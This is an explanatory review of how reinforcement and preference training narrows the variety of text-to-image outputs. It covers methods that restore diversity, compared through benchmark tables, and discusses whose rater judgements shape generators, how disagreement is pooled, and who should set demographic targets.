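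In a simple example, each picture is a single number, and the final step adds noise with a variance of 1 to a centre. If half of the centres lie at −5 and half at +5, the finished pictures have a variance of 26. If training moves every centre to +5, the variance falls to 1, but the entropy of the final step stays the same.

Tan and colleagues' alternative, perceptual entropy, is high when random noise noticeably changes a picture's content. At each step, they convert both the noisy picture and the centre of its distribution into ordinary images, pass them through an encoder and compare the results. One version, Perc-EC, adds the average over all steps, weighted by λ, to the picture's reward. Another, Perc-VC, penalizes a mismatch between probabilities computed from the encoder's features and those computed in the model's own compressed representation. When Tan and colleagues added such terms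 as a separate loss, the terms conflicted with the reward and made training unstable, a problem they solved by including the terms in the reward.

The table gives results for FLUX.1-dev, trained on PickScore. The runs in the last three rows used PickScore's own encoder, so the Vendi Scores, which use DINO, are an independent check.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
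| None (original model) | 0.226 | 1.089 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.375 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.289 | 3.64 |
| Flow-GRPO with ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 1.362 | 2.74 |
| Perc-VC, λ = 0.03 | 0.246 | 1.489 | 3.61 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.446 | 4.10 |
| Perc-EC, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.340 | 6.41 |

The ordinary entropy bonus didn't help, as the theory predicts. Perc-VC preserved as much variety as the KL penalty and reached the highest PickScore. Perc-EC with λ = 0.10 made the images more varied than the original model's, but kept only about half of the improvement in PickScore. The extra computation lengthened training by 1% with PickScore's encoder and 3% with DINO.

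All the figures in the table are automatic scores, and a picture can differ from the others because it has a defect. However, the most varied version still beat the original model on all six quality scores that Tan and colleagues used. A developer who raises λ further should look at the pictures as well as the scores.

### Rewarding pictures that stand apart

Perceptual entropy looks at one picture's path at a time. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, compare the pictures in a group directly. They compute the DreamSim distance between every two pictures for a prompt and use a clustering algorithm to sort similar ones together. If n of the N pictures fall into a cluster, each of them earns a bonus of

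√(N / n)

which the trainer multiplies by a weight and adds to the quality score. Suppose 20 of 24 pictures show an elephant from the front and 4 show it from the side. Each side view earns 2.45 and each front view 1.10. The principle is the same as in Fair-GRPO, which rewards rare categories, but here the clusters come from the pictures themselves. In one of Liu, Huang and colleagues' runs, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at training step 720. The bonus reinforced it, and the model was still producing such views later in training.

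DiverseGRPO also changes the KL penalty. Liu, Huang and colleagues generated pictures that shared their first denoising steps and then separated, and found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. Those steps settle the layout and main subject, while later ones fill in detail. The usual penalty divides the squared change in each step's mean by the variance of the noise. Because that variance is greatest early on, the penalty is weakest in the steps that most affect diversity. DiverseGRPO drops the division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps, so the later steps can be optimised for reward without it.

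On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiverseGRPO's images had an average DreamSim distance of 0.152, compared with 0.128 for Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, and all four quality scores were slightly higher. On FLUX.1-dev, the distance rose from 0.138 to 0.158. DiverseGRPO also uses DreamSim to cluster images during training, so this measure is partly circular. But its images also stayed closer to the original model's by FID, a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images. The results don't include figures for the original model's variety, so they don't show how much of the loss DiverseGRPO prevented.

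Liu, Li and colleagues supply that comparison, because they reran DiverseGRPO beside their own method, DRIFT. It has three parts:

- For each update, the generator makes twice as many pictures as it needs, and the trainer keeps the half that lie closest together. This removes pictures with extreme rewards, which would otherwise cause large shifts in probability.
- The trainer adds random noise to the numerical form of the prompt, more in the early steps than in the late ones, so that one prompt leads to a wider range of pictures.
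- Each picture earns a bonus for its distance from the rest of the group. A cap on the bonus limits what a distorted picture can gain by being unusual.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, again trained on PickScore. Recall measures how much of the original model's range of images the trained model still covers, and the reward is PickScore rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Training | DreamSim distance | Recall | Reward |
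|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.647 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

By DreamSim distance, DiverseGRPO prevented about a quarter of the loss of variety and DRIFT about a third. The results are worse by recall, with even DRIFT's images covering only 17% of the original range. Recall is the more independent measure, because DRIFT trains on DreamSim. It is also stricter, because recall falls when a model moves to a new but equally varied style.

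DRIFT reached a higher reward than GRPO, which is surprising because GRPO optimizes only reward. Generating twice as many candidates and exploring more widely may both have helped. Liu, Li and colleagues also present a theorem that the diversity bonus leaves the best solution unchanged, but if so, the bonus couldn't keep that solution varied. The theorem also seems to conflict with their own derivation, in which the bonus over a whole path adds up to a multiple of the finished picture's diversity, so the more unusual of two pictures with equal rewards gets a higher total.

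### Combining the original model with the tuned one

Developers can also leave the training alone and bring back the original model when they generate pictures. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, did this with a method called Annealed Importance Guidance. At each denoising step it blends the two models' predictions:

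γ × original model's prediction + (1 − γ) × tuned model's prediction

The weight γ falls from 1 to 0, so the original model controls the early steps, which determine the composition, and the tuned model controls the later ones.

Jena and colleagues sought an alternative to the KL penalty, whose weight a developer must choose before training. SDXL gave good images with a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Testing each weight took four hours on eight H100 processors. With the blend, a user can try many schedules for γ without retraining the model. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants judged the blended images more diverse and of higher quality than images from the tuned model alone.

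*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradual blend with a handover, in which the original model runs the first steps alone and the tuned model runs the rest. The tuned model was SDXL, trained on the preference score HPSv2.1 with ReFL, a method that uses the reward model's gradients to adjust the generator directly. Handing over after 20 of 40 steps raised the average distance between images of the same prompt from 0.153 to 0.232. The HPSv2.1 score fell from 39.3 to 37.0, but the other scores, including the match to the prompt, changed little or improved. Much of the lost score may therefore have come from overfitting to HPSv2.1.

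An ordinary tuned model needs many steps to improve a picture because it has learned to start improving it early. Sorokin and colleagues therefore also trained a model for the late steps alone, a method they call ImageReFL. In training, the model starts from a real photograph with some noise added and learns to turn it into a finished image that scores well. SDXL then needed the tuned model for only the last 5 of 40 steps. Compared with the simple handover, the distance between images was slightly lower, at 0.212, but ImageReward rose from 1.445 to 1.519.

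Twenty people compared rows of images from ImageReFL and ordinary ReFL in four set-ups, casting 4,800 votes across the whole study. They judged ImageReFL's images more diverse in 69% to 77% of cases. They also found them more attractive in 69% to 73% of cases in three set-ups, but in only 46% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1. Both the handover and the blend need two sets of weights, which Sorokin and colleagues call the main limitation for large models. The blend must also run both models at every step where γ is between 0 and 1.

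### Turning down the guidance

Users who have only one model can still lower its guidance scale. With guidance, the network makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At w = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values push the picture towards whatever distinguishes that prompt from others. Roughly, guidance weights each picture by its fit to the prompt, raised to the power w. If a stereotypical picture fits the word "doctor" twice as well as an unusual one, its advantage is about 181 to 1 at w = 7.5, but only 8 to 1 at w = 3.

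Lowering guidance is easy to try, but the pictures then match the prompt less well, and an untuned model may need guidance to maintain quality. Sorokin and colleagues ran their original models at guidance scales of 7.5 and 5.0 because quality dropped significantly without guidance. Their tuned models worked best with no guidance, so restoring the variety that such models lose in training requires another method.

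CADS, another method used during generation, weakens the prompt's influence in the early steps. In Liu, Li and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised the original model's DreamSim distance from 0.647 to 0.687 but lowered its reward from 0.173 to 0.157. The outputs were more varied than those of any trained model in the comparison.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | How failure shows |
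|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | preference pairs and output probabilities | one more weight to tune | single answers are less reliable |
| MARA | output probabilities and a cut-off for "good" | a correction to each reward | strange outputs that fool the reward model |
| Perceptual entropy | an image encoder | 1–3% more training time | quality scores fall as λ rises |
| DiverseGRPO | a similarity model and a number of clusters | comparing all images in a group | rewards for trivial differences |
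| DRIFT | a similarity model | twice as many images per update | distorted images that earn the bonus |
| Blend or handover | the original and tuned models | a second model in memory | the original model's faults return |
| Lower guidance | a model that uses guidance | none | images match the prompt less well |

Any method can appear to preserve variety by training the generator less, since a copy saved early in training is usually more varied and less improved. A fair test compares methods at the same level of quality, measured by a score that none of them trained on. Developers should also include an early copy from ordinary training, because if it does as well as the new method, they can stop training sooner instead.

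For a team already running GRPO on images, perceptual entropy looks like the easiest method to add. A team that has finished training can try a handover first, because it needs no new training and the switching point is easy to change. Soft Preference Learning and MARA have the clearest theory, but the evidence for them comes from outside image generation.

### More variety, same doctors

None of these methods has a target for gender or race, and the main experiments don't measure either. Greater variety could change the shares of each gender or race, but it could also come entirely from other features. Suppose the distance between two pictures of doctors is 1 if the people differ in perceived gender, plus 1 if the rooms differ. If 6% of the doctors are women and every doctor is in the same room, the average distance between two pictures is 0.11. Training that spreads the pictures evenly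 across ten rooms raises the average to 1.01, even if the share of women stays at 6%. An even split by gender in the original room would raise it only to 0.50.

A bonus for unusual pictures favours the only picture of a woman in a group if the encoder distinguishes her from the men. But DiverseGRPO could cluster her picture with those of men in the same pose and give the larger bonus to a picture of a man seen from behind. DRIFT might discard her picture before the update, since it keeps only the half of the pictures that are most alike.

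Soft Preference Learning and MARA spread probability over individual outputs, so a group with more possible outputs can keep a larger share. For example, if a generator can make 94 different pictures of men and 6 of women, all equally good and each with a probability of 1%, both methods would leave women at 6% because the probabilities are already equal. If the only two outputs were "a man" and "a woman", MARA would produce an even split, and Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 would raise women from 6% to 43% even if raters had no preference.

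A handover can at best restore the original model's variety. If the early steps also determine a person's perceived gender, which is plausible but untested here, a handover would undo a shift caused by preference training and return the share of women among SDXL's doctors to about 6%. Lowering guidance might raise that share further, if part of the skew comes from guidance exaggerating the model's associations with the word "doctor".

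In the PopAlign experiments, two methods that add variety during generation made SDXL's images more balanced by perceived race, but PopAlign, which uses named groups, balanced them much more.

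## Whose judgements count and how disagreement is combined

For PopAlign and MultiMaxPO, researchers chose the groups and set equal shares as the target. In ordinary preference training, raters' choices affect the mix of people in the outputs without anyone stating a target. Both approaches depend on whose judgements count, and a developer who collects judgements from many people also needs a rule for combining them.

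### Who shapes the target

Developers have the most influence. They decide which images to compare, whom to hire as raters and which answers to throw away. They also write the instructions, and the wording affects how much attractiveness sways the raters. Raters choose within those limits. Users write the prompts and sometimes rate images too, as on Pick-a-Pic, but their ratings don't include those of people who stopped using a generator because it never drew anyone like them.

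The groups of people shown in generated images usually have no say in how those images are judged. A Black woman who practises medicine can reasonably object to pictures of doctors that leave out people like her, even if she has never used an image generator. Her interest can conflict with that of a user who needs one picture for a leaflet and is happy with a man. The harm from thousands of such leaflets falls mostly on people who had no part in making them.

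### Who the raters are

Developers of the public image datasets describe their raters only briefly.

| Dataset | Raters | Reported background |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | volunteers from social media | anonymous |
| HPD v2 | 57 contractors | 32 women and 25 men; 7 aged 35 or above; 50 with a college or university education |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 people per pair | 56% women; 89% aged 18 to 40 |
| ImageRewardDB | annotators hired through a company | 96% with at least a college education |

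A dataset can contain many comparisons but represent few people. Wu and colleagues had 50 labellers and 7 quality checkers for HPD v2. If the labellers shared the work equally, each supplied about 13,000 of the 645,090 training comparisons. Collecting more comparisons from the same people reduces random error but doesn't add other people's preferences.

Hiring annotators can narrow the range of tastes further. Xu and colleagues tested candidates for ImageRewardDB and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators. Like HPSv3's filter on disputed pairs, this can remove real differences in taste along with carelessness. Wu and colleagues were more flexible and could still hire a candidate who often disagreed with the checkers if the candidate explained their choices well.

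Ma and colleagues see their HPDv3 team's youth as an advantage because young people know current fashions. That makes sense for a clothing retailer, but less so for a general-purpose image generator. Team totals also can't show whether older raters chose differently, because they don't link each choice to the person who made it.

A modest difference in preferences between groups of raters could have a large effect on what a generator produces. Suppose that women choose a picture of a woman over a comparable picture of a man 70% of the time, and that men do so 45% of the time. A pool of raters that is 30% women would then choose the picture of the woman 52.5% of the time, and an evenly split pool 57.5%. At β = 0.1, the best generator under the training objective would raise the share of women in SDXL's pictures of doctors from 6% to 15% with the first pool and to 57% with the second. These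 preferences are invented, and the real effect would depend heavily on how much the groups differ.

### Safety ratings from thirty groups

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured such differences for harmful images. They took 1,000 prompt-image pairs from a public collection of attempts to make image generators produce harmful output. Of these, 450 concerned bias, 300 sexual content and 250 violence. Five people trained in safety policy had already judged each pair, and the researchers prioritised pairs on which these judgements were most evenly split.

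They then recruited raters online from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. The resulting dataset, DIVE, has 31,980 responses from 637 people. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Most pairs had ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups.

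The average differences were small. The probability that a randomly chosen woman rates harm to herself higher than a randomly chosen man rates harm to himself was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. On the same measure, the largest ethnic difference was 0.57, between Black and White raters, and the largest age difference was 0.503. When people judged harm to others, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters.

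Small average differences can still change a decision. Safety teams often average three to five ratings per image, so Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latino and Black raters would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 pairs that the other raters passed, or about 6% of the bias category. This share is probably higher than it would be for ordinary images, because the researchers selected pairs that divided people.

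Grouping raters broadly also hid some of the agreement. The researchers divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a value above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The youngest adults as a whole scored 1.04, but young Black adults scored 1.39. After a correction for the number of tests, results remained significant only for Black raters as a whole and the two younger groups of Black raters.

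The policy-trained raters and two automatic safety classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias pairs, many of which the wider pool considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues don't know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they can't tell whether training or background explains the difference. They also used the higher of each person's two harm ratings, which made the wider pool look stricter.

Simulated raters were a poor substitute for real ones. The researchers told a small Gemma model to answer as a member of each group, and its ratings correlated at only 0.23 with that group's actual ratings. A larger model might do better.

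### Models trained on each group's ratings

If groups give different ratings, models trained on those ratings may behave differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this on language models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2026). They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five chatbot answers to prompts about gender. People rated each answer on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings.

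Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, which uses only the order of the rating levels, so they aren't differences in average score. We also can't tell from them whether two groups saw different qualities in an answer or used the scale differently.

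Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, for each of seven base models. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants' raised them by 0.046.

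The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The table shows how much toxicity fell under five ways of preparing the same ratings for training.

| What the developer keeps | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 0.146 |
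| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

Requiring full agreement discards most of the data, which may be enough to explain the result in the last row. The amount of data is less likely to explain why averaging does better than majority voting, since both reduce the ratings for each answer to one. Unlike a majority vote, an average reflects the minority's view.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more people improves safety. Their comparison of groups doesn't support this so clearly, because a developer who chose raters by these scores would prefer White, liberal and female participants. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness, which may be closer to some groups' views than to others'. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but choosing the experts is also a decision about whose judgements count. Developers therefore can't decide whose ratings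 should count by comparing these scores.

### Whose preferences reward models match

Preference training can also serve people in some places better than others. According to Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Ryan and colleagues (2024) found that it changed language models' performance unequally across locations. Li, Fang and colleagues looked for a cause in the reward models. They used conversations rated by more than 1,500 people around the world to check how often each of nine reward models ranked two answers in the same order as the user had.

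For location, the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups ranged from 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points, and the differences were statistically significant for eight of the nine models. Gaps by religion were larger, from 7.8 to 16.1 points, while those by gender ranged from 0.8 to 5.6. However, a gap between extremes tends to be larger when there are many small groups, and one model's 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant.

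Li, Fang and colleagues suggest that the location gaps may arise because data-labelling work is concentrated in a few countries. They didn't test this, and developers seldom publish enough about their raters for others to test it. The choice of preference data probably matters, since two reward models built on the same base model had location gaps of 8.1 and 5.1 points.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that a reward model's agreement with people's opinions depended more on the choice of model than on the demographic group, though some groups consistently ranked higher than others. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF moved language models towards the opinions of liberal, wealthier and more educated people, and that the models reflected those of older and religious people less well.

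Apart from the DIVE study, this evidence comes from text, and none of these studies trained an image generator on different groups' ratings. The evidence shows that the choice of raters can matter, but not how much it would change a set of generated images.

### What pooling hides

A standard reward model is trained without information about who made each choice. If half the raters strongly prefer bold posters and the other half strongly prefer plain ones, each kind wins half its comparisons and both get the same score. They would also get the same score if no rater had a preference, so a developer who sees only the scores can't tell whether raters disagree or are indifferent.

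In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is absent from the training data, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to appear, a reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others.

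Suppose 100 raters rank three pictures of a doctor: a glossy portrait (A), a candid photograph (B) and a sketch (C). A picture earns two points for each first place and one for each second place.

| Ranking | Raters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 140 | 40 |

A majority of 60 to 40 prefers A to B, but B wins the count. If the developer removes C, which is nobody's first choice, A wins by 60 points to 40.

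This reversal would greatly change what a trained generator produces. With all three pictures in the data, the Bradley-Terry formula gives B a score about 0.31 higher than A's. At β = 0.1, a generator that started with equal shares would in theory produce B about 21 times as often as A. Without C in the data, it would produce A about 58 times as often as B. A developer's choice of which pictures to compare can therefore determine which style prevails, perhaps without the developer knowing it.

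The choice of B is easy to defend, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40 people put A last. But Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 supporters of A falsely ranked the sketch (C) above the candid photograph (B), A would win with 120 points, against 100 for C and 80 for B. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who want to influence a popular generator might.

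### The average and the worst-off group

Comparisons record which output a person prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information lowers the benefit by one point for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by twenty points for each of the other 20%. Including it would raise the average benefit by 3.2 points, but 80% of users would prefer the answer without it.

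A developer could instead ask for ratings and train the model to predict the average. This gives strong preferences more weight, but it assumes that one person's four out of five means the same as another's, and it rewards anyone who exaggerates. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because preferences of different strengths can lead to identical choices.

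An average also depends on how much weight each group gets. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses language models to predict different groups' opinions, and tests the groups' own weights, equal weights and inverse weights. Equal weights help a small group, but they also count each of its members more than a member of a large group.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) protects the worst-off group instead of optimising for the average. Its algorithm sorts the feedback into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each, and trains the generator to raise the score of the lowest-scoring group. In one example, most raters wanted film reviews to be positive and a minority wanted them to be short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews without regard to length.

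They also prove what they call an impossibility result, which sets a minimum for how far ordinary RLHF leaves a group short of what a model trained only for that group would achieve. The shortfall is larger for groups with distinctive preferences and a small share of the feedback. But groups that want different things from the same model can't all get their ideal under any rule. So the theorem explains why ordinary RLHF serves small groups poorly, but it doesn't by itself show that protecting the worst-off is the right response.

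Choosing the output that is best for the worst-off group requires comparing scores across groups, which preference data doesn't allow. Suppose the majority scores two styles at 0.9 and 0.7, and the minority scores them at 0.1 and 0.5. The second style is better under this rule because its lowest score is 0.5 instead of 0.1. Adding one point to both of the minority's scores changes none of its choices, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between scores. But the majority is then the worst-off group, and the first style is better. To apply the rule, someone has to decide what level of satisfaction a score of zero represents for each group.

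The rule can also give a very small group great power over everyone else's pictures. This is easier to accept when the group faces real harm than when it only dislikes a colour.

### Modelling the spread

Distributional preference learning keeps the disagreement in the reward model. One version gives each output a mean score μ and a spread σ, so the chance that a rater prefers a to b becomes

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

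where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the method on chatbot data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The model didn't know which instruction a rater had followed. It could attribute 89% of the variation in scores to the answers when trained on the first kind of data and 77% when trained on the second, but only 53% when trained on both, so it had detected the conflict.

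A reward model can estimate a range of scores for each answer, then rank answers by a pessimistic score near the bottom of that range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The best pessimistic version did so 13% of the time and was nearly as accurate at judging helpfulness.

The same caution could reduce the variety of pictures. A pessimistic score favours images that nobody dislikes, so a bold poster loses to a bland one even if half the raters love it. A developer also can't tell from the spread whether people disagree because of taste, prejudice or carelessness. The spread is more useful for finding prompts that divide raters, so that someone can look at the pictures and ask why.

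### A model for each taste

Groups don't need to compromise if each can have its own images. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) introduces a reward model that takes a description of the user as well as the image, and uses the model to improve prompts. One user's preferences led to darker lighting. The model can also represent a demographic group by averaging the learned profiles of its members. The paper concludes that existing reward models wrongly equate strong colour with quality because of whose tastes they reflect.

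A group's average profile can become a stereotype of its members' tastes. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A user's gender or ethnicity is therefore a weak guide to what that user wants. Developers can avoid guessing from group membership by learning from the user's own choices, but this requires collecting more personal data.

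A single model that follows requests needs less information about its users than personal models do, but it must still be able to produce the alternatives. Dierking and colleagues found that their one-sided training weakened this ability in language models. Personal models also do not protect the people depicted. If every user who prefers male doctors gets only male doctors, those users may all be satisfied, but women may still disappear from the pictures that others see.

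### Deliberation in Montreal

People can also discuss what they want before anyone trains a model. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) spent two years discussing pictures of public spaces, such as parks and streets, with 30 community organizations in Montreal, including groups for disabled people, immigrants and older residents. Participants proposed 634 ideas about what makes a space inclusive. In workshops and 34 interviews, they reduced these to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

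Eighteen participants then compared pairs of images on up to three of the criteria at a time, and the researchers used 35,510 of these annotations to train SDXL with DPO. In about 2,200 new comparisons, participants preferred the trained model 32% of the time, the original 14% of the time, and neither half the time. The trained model drew clearer paths and more seating but didn't reliably add ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages.

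DPO needs one winner per pair, so the researchers combined the criteria by majority vote. If a participant preferred the left picture for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the training data recorded only that the left one won. The workshops had identified inclusivity as important, but two other criteria could outvote it. Participants were also most often neutral about inclusivity and diversity, and the researchers did not use neutral answers in training.

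Mushkani and colleagues suggest that neutral answers may mean that preferences are balanced or that the differences are too subtle to see. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that includes this project, treats neutral answers as a reason to hold further discussions, revise the criteria or limit how people use the model. That seems wiser than training the model more heavily on a preference that half the answers don't express.

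Deliberation lets people explain their reasons and lets disabled residents help define accessibility, which a quick choice between two pictures can't do. But it is slow, and the people who attend may not represent those who stay away. The researchers contacted 100 organizations to find their 30. Two participants who joined after the workshops showed no clear preference for the trained model, unlike most of the others. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but the model may have suited people who took part in the discussions better than the wider public.

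### A stated target

A developer can also set a target for the balance of views, separate from the preference score. Dierking and colleagues propose a "pluralism target", which specifies how often each perspective should appear in a language model's answers. Training then maximizes the usual reward while keeping the answers close to those shares. In their experiments, this method improved the reward on one dimension and brought the balance of views on another closer to the target.

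If the method were applied to the pictures of doctors with a target of equal shares, and training met that target exactly, the best generator would draw women half the time. The raters' preferences would still determine which pictures of women and of men it drew most often, but a preference for one gender over the other would no longer affect the split. The method has not been shown to work on images, where a classifier would have to recognize each group.

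Stating a target avoids several of the earlier problems. The shares don't depend on whether the comparisons include a third picture or on a few percentage points of preference, and anyone can read what the developer intended. But the developer may have chosen a bad target, and it applies to everybody.

### Who has the authority to decide

One argument for a stated target is that preferences are the wrong kind of evidence about representation. Even if 80% of raters preferred pictures of male doctors, it would be unfair to leave women out. A small group will lose such a vote however carefully the developer counts it, but its claim to appear doesn't depend on how many other people want to see it. On this view, raters can judge whether a picture is sharp or attractive, but the mix of people is a question of fairness. Abdel Magid and colleagues also found that reward models favour whatever is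 demographically dominant, which is another reason to distrust their scores.

One objection to a fixed target is that it also rests on someone's judgement. Fairness alone does not determine whether to use equal shares, workforce shares or a list of five racial groups, and reasonable people disagree about all of them. Developers' good intentions do not prevent mistakes either, as Gemini's images of diverse German soldiers showed. Ali and colleagues cite Lazar and Nelson's criticism that AI safety already reflects the views of too narrow a group of people. If the same people write the target, replacing raters' preferences with a policy may only reduce the number of people whose views count.

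This reply refutes any claim that a target is neutral, but a written policy still differs from an unexamined preference score. People can dispute a published figure of 50% more easily than a preference that emerged from fifty contractors' rankings, the developer's choice of images and the value of β. Ratings are still the better guide to which pictures look good, so it is sensible to use them for quality and to set the composition openly, after consulting the people depicted.

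The remaining question is who makes the final decision, and Ali and colleagues trace two versions of it in earlier work. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task is to find a fair process for deciding between values. Kasirzadeh in 2024 separated how to define a value such as fairness from who defines it. A company could ask a citizens' panel, follow a regulator, or publish its own policy and accept complaints. In practice, companies have usually decided alone, as OpenAI did when it chose the world's population as the target for DALL-E 2.
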